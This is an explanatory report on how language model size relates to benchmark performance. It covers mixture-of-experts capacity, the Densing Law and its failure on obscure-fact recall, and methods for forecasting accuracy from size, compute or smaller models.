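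Total parameters predict better than active parameters, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that it is partly due to range restriction, because active counts vary much less between models than total counts do. The typical prediction error is only about a third larger for the line based on active parameters than for the line based on total parameters.

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Dense models of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much, though the gap would have been more than tenfold if only active parameters counted. At that ratio, a 1T mixture-of-experts model could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, compared with 2 trillion for a dense model of the same size.

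*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri et al., 2024) explains why mixture-of-experts models are good at memorising. To memorise n unrelated examples, a dense model needs roughly n parameters, all of them active. A mixture-of-experts model can divide the examples among its experts and send each token to the expert that holds the relevant ones. It still needs roughly n parameters in total, but only about √(n × m) active ones, where m is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. With a million examples and a width of 100, this is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

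Adding experts helps less with some kinds of reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues studied the simple problem of deciding whether a graph has a path of exactly two steps between two given points. In a one-layer model, attention must first gather the relevant information into a representation of limited width. If the representation is too narrow, adding experts cannot recover the missing information, but a slightly wider dense model can solve the problem.

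The proof covers only one-layer models, but Jelassi and colleagues found a similar difference in full language models trained on 65 billion tokens. At the same total size, mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense ones on questions about world knowledge but did worse on mathematics.

### Can a model have too many experts for mathematics?

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compares models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, all trained on the same 125 billion tokens. With active parameters held fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and raised accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, but accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell.

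One likely reason is that extra experts spread the training text more thinly. If each token goes to 2 of 8 experts, an average expert processes 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens. With 2 of 256, it processes only about 1 billion. The extra experts add room for facts, but each is trained on less text from which to learn a general skill. GSM8K accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6B parameters in this experiment.

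The number of active parameters also mattered. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better in mathematics. Activating a smaller share of the experts still helped at a small computing budget, but less sparse models did better at larger budgets. Results on programming tests followed the same pattern.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested whether methods applied after pretraining could make up for the decline. They took a majority vote over 128 attempts per problem and, in a separate experiment, used reinforcement learning on GSM8K training problems. Both methods raised scores, but models with too many experts still did worse than those near the optimum.

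These results do not mean that today's largest models have too many experts. With the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen3's dense models, a 235B model would have about 150 training tokens per total parameter, well above the 20 at which reasoning peaked, so adding total parameters should still improve reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues also expect larger training sets to favour sparser models. This may explain why total parameters predicted Qwen3's AIME25 scores better than active parameters did, although Nakamura and colleagues tested much smaller models on GSM8K, a much easier test.

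Increasing the number of experts can also reduce the active parameter count. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) considers models with a fixed total size and a fixed share of experts active. The attention parameters are always active, but they make up a smaller share of the total as the number of experts grows. Suppose one expert in eight is active and each expert is three quarters the size of a layer's attention block. The model then uses 25% of its parameters per token with 8 experts but only 14% with 64. The paper attributes a loss of performance to this reduction in active parameters.

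A model can have a lower training loss but worse test scores. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes models with "null" experts, which do no computation. As the share of null experts grew, with average computation held constant, training loss kept falling, but test scores peaked when about half the experts were null.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that mixture-of-experts models had the best accuracy for a given amount of computation on AIME25, HMMT25 and GPQA Diamond. Together, these studies suggest that the number of active parameters understates a mixture-of-experts model's mathematical ability, while the total number can overstate it.

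### Broad and agentic tests

Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index combines nine tests. Several are agentic, meaning the model must complete a task in many steps, such as by running commands in a terminal. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 15% of the score comes from a factual test called AA-Omniscience and another 10% from a set of expert questions, half of them about knowledge. Factual knowledge therefore accounts for about a fifth of the index.

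In December 2026, the best open model with fewer than 4B active parameters scored 11, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026). The larger models' scores come from the firm's comparison of open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 2.8B | 11 |
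| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | about 30B | 6 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | about 4B | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B | 16B | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800B | 104B | 46 |

On the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores more than four times as high as MiniCPM5-15B. Models with so few active parameters come much closer to the leaders in competition mathematics. The smaller MiniCPM5-2B is only 9 points behind GLM 5.2 on AIME26. The gap there is small partly because of a ceiling effect, whereas no model in the table scores half the available points on the index.

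The table compares the best small model with some of the strongest large ones, which exaggerates the usual gap. Thinking Machines' Inkling has more than 800B parameters, making it larger than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it scores only 25. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* gives a median score of 19 for open models of similar size. Muse Glimmer also scores below MiniCPM5-15B despite having twice as many total parameters and eleven times as many active ones.

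Scores on an earlier version of the index show that a 27B model can come close to much larger models on a broad set of tests, as well as in mathematics. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52, one point below both the 753B GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has well over a trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 had scored 57. These scores are not comparable with the current ones. Inkling, for example, scored 41 on the earlier version and 25 on the newer one.

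The net AA-Omniscience score is also a poor measure of how many facts a model has stored. It is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so a model that declined every question would score zero. MiniCPM5-15B scores −2, which Artificial Analysis describes as a relative strength. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the much larger Inkling a score of +2. Inkling answered 40% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 63% of the rest, or about 38% of the total. A small model could score nearly the same by knowing much less and declining more often.

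Inkling and Inkling Small, two models from the same developer, allow a closer comparison. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports scores of 40 and 41 on the earlier index, although Inkling Small has less than a third of Inkling's total and active parameters. The smaller model did slightly better on GPQA Diamond (89% to 87%) and Humanity's Last Exam (32% to 30%). The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* notes that it did worse on agentic tasks and factual knowledge.

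The storage argument predicts Inkling Small's weaker factual knowledge, but the gap on agentic tasks could have several causes. A larger model's broader knowledge may help with these tasks, and performance also depends on training with tools and long sequences of actions. The two models came out two weeks apart and may have had different post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

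## How fast does the size needed for a given score shrink?

The number of parameters an open base model needs to reach a given score halves about every three and a half months, according to the best-known estimate, the Densing Law. The estimate is based on the most efficient models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It does not hold for obscure facts, which recent models recall little better than models of the same size from 2023.

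### How the Densing Law measures a model

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compare each model with a family of reference models that share one training recipe. A model's effective parameter size is the size a reference model would need to reach the same score. The model's capability density is its effective size divided by its actual size. If a 2B model scores as well as a 6B reference model, its effective size is 6B and its density is 3.

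Training reference models at every size would cost too much, so the team trained six small ones, from 0.005B to 0.8B parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, including reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. They then fitted the formula

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula without the fixed term E.

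Most of these small models do no better than guessing on the tests, so they cannot show how loss translates into a score. For that step, the team used larger, fully trained models from their own MiniCPM family and fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = d + c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l)))

Here d is roughly the score from guessing, c + d is the highest possible score, l is the loss at the midpoint and γ sets the steepness.

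To find a model's effective size, Xiao and colleagues run both formulas backwards. They turn the model's score S into a loss, and the loss into the size of a reference model trained on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c/(S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b/D₀^β) / a)^(−1/α)

density ρ = N̂ / N

The method relies on a long extrapolation. The largest of the six small models was trained on about 50 billion tokens, while the calculation describes reference models with billions of parameters and a trillion training tokens. Xiao and colleagues checked the curve that converts loss to score on two models with tens of billions of parameters, and it predicted their scores well, but this check does not test the formula that predicts loss from size at that scale.

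### A doubling every three to four months

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to 29 open base models, starting with Llama 1 from February 2023. They left out post-trained models because post-training varies widely and may include data similar to the tests. The five tests were MMLU, MATH, a set of logic problems called BBH, and two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

The law describes only the highest density reached by each date:

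ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

With t in days, A is about 0.0073, so the maximum density doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 = 95 days. The paper's figure of 3.3 months comes from rounding A to 0.007. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April 2025. Its doubling time is about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, density grows about 11-fold in a year, so a score that requires 70B parameters one year requires about 6.5B the next.

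In one of the paper's examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B roughly matched Mistral-7B with about 35% of the parameters, four months after Mistral-7B came out. The fitted rate implies that matching it after four months would take 40% of the parameters.

According to a footnote in the paper, the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. The fit has an R² above 0.9, but it looks more regular than the underlying data because a running record can never fall. The reference models were trained on the same text as the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, which is among the densest models in the results.

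Density also rises when a developer simply trains a small model for longer. Llama 1, which has a density below 0.1, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, which takes about 11 times as much computation at equal size. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better training text. Sturb and LawrenceC, who examined the law while checking Bojie Li's recall test, criticise the use of tiny in-house reference models and object that the law may largely reflect more computing power going into small models. If so, the size needed for a given score has still fallen, but training techniques have improved less than the doubling time suggests.

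Making a large model smaller did not usually raise its density in 2024. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled base models with their larger originals (pruning removes the parts of a network that seem least important). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. The others, including Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, were less dense, perhaps because they received too little further training. The later successes of distilled reasoning models came from post-training, which the law does not cover.

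### VibeThinker-3B's effective size

The line fitted to 20 open models' IMO-AnswerBench scores can serve as a rough substitute for the reference family. Solving it for size gives

effective size in billions = 10^((score − 39.3) / 13.8)

Xu and colleagues report 76.4% for VibeThinker-3B, which gives about 490B. Dividing by its 3B parameters gives a ratio of about 160.

| Model | Score | Actual size | Effective size | Ratio |
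|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B, single answer | 76.4% | 3B | 490B | 160 |
| VibeThinker-3B with CLR | 80.6% | 3B | 990B | 330 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron | 60.6% | 7B | 35B | 5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 46.2% | 14B | 3.2B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 60.8% | 671B | 36B | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.3% | 671B | 674B | 1.0 |

On a straight line like this one, the ratio is just another way of stating how far a model lies from the line:

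ratio = 10^(miss / 13.8)

VibeThinker-3B's miss of 30.5 points corresponds to a factor of 160 in model size. The typical miss among the 20 models is 8.2 points, which corresponds to a factor of about 4, so a size ratio between 0.25 and 4 is unremarkable.

These ratios are a different measure from Xiao and colleagues' capability densities. The 20 models come from many developers and have all had post-training, while the Densing Law uses base models and a single reference recipe. The line is also fitted to scores from one mathematics test instead of five varied ones. A ratio of 1 here means average for these 20 models, so adding newer and better models to the fit would lower every other model's ratio.

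The answer also depends heavily on the test. A line fitted in the same way to the 20 models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rises by 11.3 points per tenfold increase in size. VibeThinker-3B scores 70.2% on this test, which gives it an effective size of about 22B, compared with 490B for olympiad mathematics. Its ratio of effective to actual size on GPQA Diamond is 7, not far outside the normal scatter.

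### Why the ratio is unstable on a flat curve

When accuracy rises slowly with size, a small change in score corresponds to a large change in effective size. The table shows this for the three slopes found earlier on IMO-AnswerBench.

| Models in the fit | Slope per tenfold increase in size | One extra point multiplies effective size by | Ten extra points multiply it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B or less | 28 points | 1.09 | 2.3 |
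| All 20 | 13.8 points | 1.18 | 5.3 |
| Above 100B | 7 points | 1.39 | 27 |

VibeThinker-3B scores in the range of the largest models, where the slope is least certain. Its single-answer score corresponds to a model of about 490B parameters on the line through all 20 models, but about 740B on a line through only the eight above 100B. With CLR, which combines 32 attempts, the estimates rise to about 990B and 2,800B.

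Even if the 20-model line were exact, VibeThinker-3B's effective size would be uncertain. Its score of 76.4% on 400 problems has a standard error of at most 2.1 points, and a 95% interval of 4.2 points either way corresponds to effective sizes from about 240B to 990B.

Xiao and colleagues' S-shaped curve has the same problem near its upper limit. As a score approaches the highest possible value, the loss the formula assigns to it keeps falling. But a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens can't have a loss below b/D₀^β, however large it is, so a model whose score corresponds to a lower loss has no finite effective size.

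The instability also makes it risky to estimate a rate of progress from two models. DeepSeek R1 and V3.2 are the same size and came out about six months apart, but their effective sizes differ by a factor of 19, whereas the law's doubling every 3.5 months would give a factor of about 3.3. Another six and a half months later, VibeThinker-3B came within 2 points of V3.2 with 1/224 of the parameters, whereas the law would suggest about 1/3.6. Neither pair contradicts the law, because it tracks the densest models and large models are often not among them. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-405B had excellent scores but was not especially dense. But the law was a poor guide to how small a model could be and still roughly match V3.2.

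### Factual recall has barely improved at fixed size

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li tested whether the Densing Law also holds for obscure facts. The test used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and the formula

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

The coefficient β₂ is the monthly gain in accuracy for models of the same size. In this fit, a tenfold increase in size adds 14.9 points, so a doubling adds 14.9 × 0.301, or about 4.5 points. If effective size doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at fixed size would rise by about 1.29 points a month, or 15 points a year.

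The measured gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and about a tenth of what the law implies. Even at the top of the interval, effective size would take about 14 months to double.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* confirms this result on the first version of the data, which had scoring errors and faulty questions. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, both when the analysis controlled for developer and model family and when it excluded the models that had helped sort the questions by difficulty.

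Li ran the same kind of regression on the scores that developers publish for four standard tests.

| Test | Number of models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |

The gains are larger on tests that require more reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a given model size rose by about 24 points per year of releases. Given the slope of 11.3 points from the 20-model GPQA line, that would mean effective size doubled in less than two months, faster than the law's rate. This conversion is rough because the slope and the gain come from different sets of models.

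### Is the law wrong or only narrower than it sounds?

Li says the recall result falsifies the Densing Law. Sturb and LawrenceC disagree, arguing that the law was never meant to cover factual recall. Their defence is only partly convincing, because Xiao and colleagues included MMLU among the law's five tests to represent knowledge-intensive tasks. But MMLU's school and university subjects come up often in training text, and many of its questions also require reasoning, so a small model can improve on it without storing many rare facts.

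Another mismatch is that the law concerns the densest model at each date, while Li's regression measures the average trend. The recall data rule out the possibility that a few exceptional models improved at the predicted rate while the rest stood still. Over the 32 months of the test, the law implies that maximum density rose about 600-fold, yet the model furthest above the recall line scored like one only seven times its size.

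The law therefore fails for obscure facts, but it may still hold for the mix of tests Xiao and colleagues fitted it to. The law's broadest reading, that a model half the size can replace today's best in a few months, is wrong for any use that depends on rare knowledge held in the model itself.

The flat trend may reflect a hard limit on storage, or developers may have used the additional training for mathematics, code and synthetic problems instead of obscure facts. Li's regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed that a model stores less when it sees each fact fewer times, so a different choice of training text could raise recall at the same size.

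### What fits on one gaming GPU

In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how long an open model that fits on a single high-end gaming graphics card takes to match the best model of any kind.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

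For example, the 32B model EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 reached 75%.

Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer. LM Arena, which uses users' votes instead of a fixed set of questions, shows the longest lag, which is consistent with this warning. Users may also value things that the other tests do not measure, such as style.

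The lag cannot be used to calculate how fast the required size shrinks, because developers do not disclose the sizes of most leading closed models. The size limit also rose during the study, from 28B parameters on Nvidia's RTX 4090 to 40B on the RTX 5090, which has more memory. Both limits assume that each parameter takes up about half a byte and that the model handles about 8,000 tokens at once. Reasoning models often write far more. Based on Epoch AI's memory figures, the RTX 5090 could fit only about 25B parameters with 20,000-token answers.

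Epoch AI's data also show how much scores rose among models of nearly the same size.

| Model with about 32B parameters | Date | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | September 2024 | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | January 2025 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | April 2025 | 66.8% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, reasoning | July 2025 | 74.0% |

The total gain is 27 points in ten months, or 2.7 points a month. This is faster than Li's average of 2.0, partly because these were among the best models of their size. More than half of the gain came between the first two models, which share a base model, and the second gave longer answers and used more computation per question. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a density based on parameters alone doesn't account for this extra computation, and suggest measuring the computation used for each answer instead.

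Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026 covers open models of any size. It puts their lag behind the best closed models since January at four months, slightly longer than in October 2025. The average gap on Epoch AI's general capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The index also includes a hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is within the 40B limit. It came out in February 2026 and scores 145, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147, April 2025). That suggests a lag of 10 to 12 months for a model of this size, but the uncertainty range for its score is 141 to 151, so the lag could be considerably shorter.

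## Can a model's accuracy be forecast from its size?

A model's size alone gives only a rough forecast of its accuracy. For an open model's score on olympiad mathematics, the 95% range is about 18 points either way. Forecasts that also use the scores of a smaller model from the same family have missed by as little as 2 points on average, though by nearly 10 for some families. All of these methods assume that a new model is trained much like earlier ones, which is not true of the small models that match much larger ones.

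### Size alone

A line fitted to 20 open models' IMO-AnswerBench scores by model size typically misses by 8.2 points. The forecast for a 3B model is 46%, with a 95% range from 28% to 64%. With so few models, the range has to extend about 2.1 times the typical miss in each direction, plus a little more because the line itself is uncertain.

If we didn't know the size of a new model that resembled the other 20, our best guess for its accuracy would be their average, 61%, give or take about 32 points. Knowing the size narrows that margin to 18 points, a smaller improvement than an R² of 0.71 may suggest.

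The line's forecasts can be checked against two models that were not used to fit it. DeepSeek V3.2-Speciale scored 84.5%, 6 points above the forecast for a 671B model and well within the forecast range. VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4%, 30 points above its forecast and 12 points above the top of its range.

If the prediction errors followed a bell curve, about one in 400 randomly chosen models would land as far from the line as VibeThinker-3B. But VibeThinker-3B was not randomly chosen, because many teams train small models and the most successful ones attract the most attention. The range describes ordinary models but is a poor guide to how well the best of many attempts will do.

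Forecasting accuracy from size assumes that training methods stay the same. Newer models tend to outscore older ones of the same size, as DeepSeek V3.2 outscores R1, so a line fitted to models from 2025 and 2026 will probably underestimate the accuracy of models released in 2027.

### Training compute

Training compute should be a better predictor than size, because it also reflects the amount of training data. Epoch AI compared training compute with accuracy on GPQA Diamond. Below 10²⁴ operations, most models barely beat random guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

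The data include Llama 2-70B (July 2023) and Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024), both released before long reasoning became common in open models. Even among models of that period, differences in training compute left much of the variation in scores unexplained. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ training operations. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 42% with about a twentieth as many.

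Reasoning models have since made the trend much less useful for forecasting. Llama 3-70B, from April 2024, took about 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 38%. Qwen3-32B, released a year later, took slightly less pretraining compute, about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND formula, and scored 66.8%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 29-point gain would have required about 250 times as much compute. The slope may still hold among models trained in similar ways, but a forecast also needs an up-to-date baseline.

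### Forecasting one test from others

In their observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues assume that a few underlying capabilities determine a model's scores on many tests. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%, and the second gave extra weight to mathematics and programming.

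The method has two steps:

S = θ × log C + ν

accuracy = σ(β · S + α)

Here C is training compute and S is the model's set of three capability scores. Each family has its own ν, which sets its starting level, and its own θ, the rate at which it turns extra compute into capability. The second equation is the same for all families, and β gives the weight of each capability on a given test. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the forecast between 0 and 100%.

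Within families, compute predicted the main capability score with an R² above 0.9. In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then forecast the scores of 30 models trained with more. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to calculate S and forecast GSM8K accuracy for direct answers, answers with written reasoning, and votes among five reasoned answers. The forecasts were accurate in all three cases and more reliable than forecasts from compute or size.

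They also published forecasts in May 2024 for models that did not yet exist. By September, they had tested the forecasts on 20 new models, including Llama-3.1-405B, and those for arithmetic and language tasks held up well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing models, because they fixed the equations before seeing the results.

The forecaster still needs the new model's scores on other benchmarks, so someone must already have trained and tested it. The method can make another test unnecessary, but it cannot by itself predict a planned model's accuracy. Forecasting from compute alone requires the first equation, and therefore at least two models from the family to estimate θ and ν.

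*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found no significant link between a model's parameter count and the error in predicting its missing benchmark scores from its other scores. Predictions were more accurate for reasoning models and when the data included other models released at about the same time.

### Forecasting a large model from a smaller one

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, developed a method for models that do not exist yet. It needs a planned model's size and number of training tokens, plus the scores of at least one other member of its family. For each underlying skill, the equation is

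skill = a + b₁ × log N + b₂ × log D + b₃ × log N × log D

where N is the parameter count and D the number of training tokens. Each family has its own a, but all families share the three slopes. One small model is therefore enough to estimate how efficient its family is, and the slopes then give the expected gain from a larger size.

A second equation converts skills into a score:

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(λ · skills + c)

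Here g is the score from guessing, λ gives the importance of each skill on the test, and c reflects how easy the test is. The S-shaped curve σ allows for the ceiling at 100%. If there is no guessing and a larger size adds 1.5 to the value inside the brackets, a model at 50% rises to 82%, while a model at 90% rises only to 98%. (The most flexible version of Sloth learns the shape of the curve from the data.)

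Maia Polo and colleagues forecast how well the largest Llama 3 Instruct, Gemma and Pythia models would do on the MATH benchmark with repeated attempts. They used the results of seven smaller models to estimate the chance of solving each problem, and the forecasts closely followed the actual results.

A broader test covered 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K and the hardest level of MATH. The method used only the smallest model in each test family to forecast the accuracy of the others. The table gives the average error in points for two families across six benchmarks, of which only GSM8K is devoted to mathematics.

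| Forecast | Yi-1.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One compute curve for all families | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Compute curve with a separate starting level for each family | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Sloth with three skills | 1.7 | 4.6 |

For these two families, most of the improvement comes from giving each family its own starting level. Sloth's shared skills make the forecasts slightly more accurate for Yi-1.5 and less accurate for Llama 3. The method does much worse for some other families, with an average error of 9.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder, which specialises in programming.

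A more flexible curve can make forecasts worse. With only the two smallest Yi-1.5 models to fit, a compute curve with its own starting level and slope for the family missed by 6.5 points, while Sloth with two skills missed by 2.1. Two models can determine a slope, but they are too few to average out the noise in their scores, and extrapolation magnifies the resulting error.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to give a range for each forecast. They use the same skill equation but treat a family's starting levels as random draws from a bell curve. They also assume that actual scores vary around the expected score μ, with variance

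μ × (1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

where a larger φ means that a benchmark is more predictable. The method combines this variation with uncertainty about the family and the fitted equations.

Cai and colleagues fitted the model to 285 language models from 170 families, counting base and fine-tuned versions as separate families. They then used smaller models from the same families to calculate 95% ranges for the scores of about ten models left out of the fit, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3 70B. Nearly all the ranges contained the actual score. Most were fairly narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, were wide because scores on these tests do not rise consistently with size.

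The two studies differ on whether parameter count or training tokens matter more for mathematics. Sloth's reasoning skill, which has large weights on GSM8K and MATH, depends mostly on parameter count and only slightly on tokens. The later framework's mathematics skill depends more on tokens (coefficient 0.77) than on parameter count (0.43). For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, the optimal model for reasoning under Sloth has 0.93B parameters and is trained on 0.18 trillion tokens, while the optimal model for mathematics under the later framework has 0.07B parameters and is trained on 2.39 trillion.

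The studies share several authors and much of their data, so the difference probably comes largely from how they define the skills. Newer models tend to have more training tokens and better data, and a regression on published models cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Both methods can forecast the accuracy of ordinary models well without establishing how much a larger size alone would improve mathematical performance.

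The main test families, such as Llama 3, Qwen2 and Yi-1.5, date from 2024, before long reasoning became common in open models. A new kind of post-training changes a family's starting level, and neither method can estimate the change until someone has trained and tested a model with it.

### Do trends from small models extrapolate?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, questioned whether such forecasts work in general. They re-examined an earlier study of how scores on 46 tasks change as pretraining loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction, or stayed low and then rose suddenly.

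The trend for a single task can also depend on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and highlighted three with clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell irregularly in one study but improved steadily in the other. The studies differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

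Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained models of up to 17B parameters at Apple and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, their formula is

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

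When accuracy is 50%, its negative natural log is 0.69. If each tenfold increase in compute halves that value, the first increase raises accuracy to 71% and the second raises it to 84%.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. GSM8K had the largest error, 5.6 points, possibly because one wrong step can spoil an otherwise correct solution.

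The test extrapolates to 6.7 times as much compute, but to a model only 2.6 times as large, because compute grows with the square of model size at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter. That is a step from about 7B to 17B parameters, whereas the 20 open models in the chart range from 3B to 1,000B.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout and excluded runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, where trends are hardest to see. Lourie and colleagues included models with as few as 0.02B parameters and looked for one shape of trend, although a task can follow a different curve and still be predictable. They acknowledge that better methods may overcome the problems they found.

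*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes forecasts of accuracy from model size as having a mixed record. It cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their size and architecture differ, as long as they were pretrained on the same data. Models from different families rarely share pretraining data.

The table compares the methods by the information they need. The results come from different tests and models, so the errors are not strictly comparable.

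| Method | Information needed about the new model | Models forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through 20 open models | Size | V3.2-Speciale and VibeThinker-3B | Misses of 6 and 30 points |
| Ruan and colleagues | Scores on other benchmarks | 30 models with more compute, 20 later ones | More accurate than forecasts from compute or size |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Size, training tokens and one smaller model's scores | Larger members of each family | Average miss of 1.7 points for Yi-1.5, 9.5 for DeepSeek-Coder |
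| Cai and colleagues | Size, training tokens and smaller models' scores | About ten models | Nearly all scores within the 95% range |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute and smaller runs with the same recipe | Runs with up to 6.7 times the compute | Average miss of 2.0 points, 5.6 on GSM8K |

### A score at release is not a ceiling

In June 2026, Sina Weibo reported that VibeThinker-3B scored 76.4% on IMO-AnswerBench. The weights of its base model had already been public for about a year and a half, and better post-training was enough to reach that score without pretraining a new model.

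Later post-training also raised the AIME25 scores of VibeThinker-1.5B's base model and of Qwen3-4B. A forecast based only on parameter count or pretraining compute would have been the same before and after this training.

Tests at release measure what a model can do with the post-training available at the time. Anyone can later apply a better method to an open-weight model, so a low mathematics score at release is weak evidence that the model will remain poor at mathematics.

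The gap between base models and the best post-trained models depends on the ability tested. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at similar pretraining compute. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of knowledge, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems.

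### The average model and the best one

An ordinary regression line estimates the average score at a given size. Someone who wants to know what a model could achieve after good post-training needs an estimate of the best scores instead. Zhang and colleagues estimate the level that 98% of post-trained models fall below, with the curve

q = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

Here C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the curve's lowest level and y₀ + L is its highest. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, which pushes the curve towards the top of the data.

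One study used thousands of models and divided those on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. It fitted a curve to each period, intended to lie above 98% of models' scores, and tested it on the next period. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. On the hardest MATH problems, too many new models scored above the curve, and the best attainable score kept rising.

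Including compute improved the forecasts only moderately. Across all six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 when the forecast ignored compute. These figures are shares of models, so they cannot be compared with errors in accuracy. The stable result for GPQA covers a short period, whereas Bojie Li's data, which run to 2026, show a clear rise on GPQA Diamond at a fixed size.

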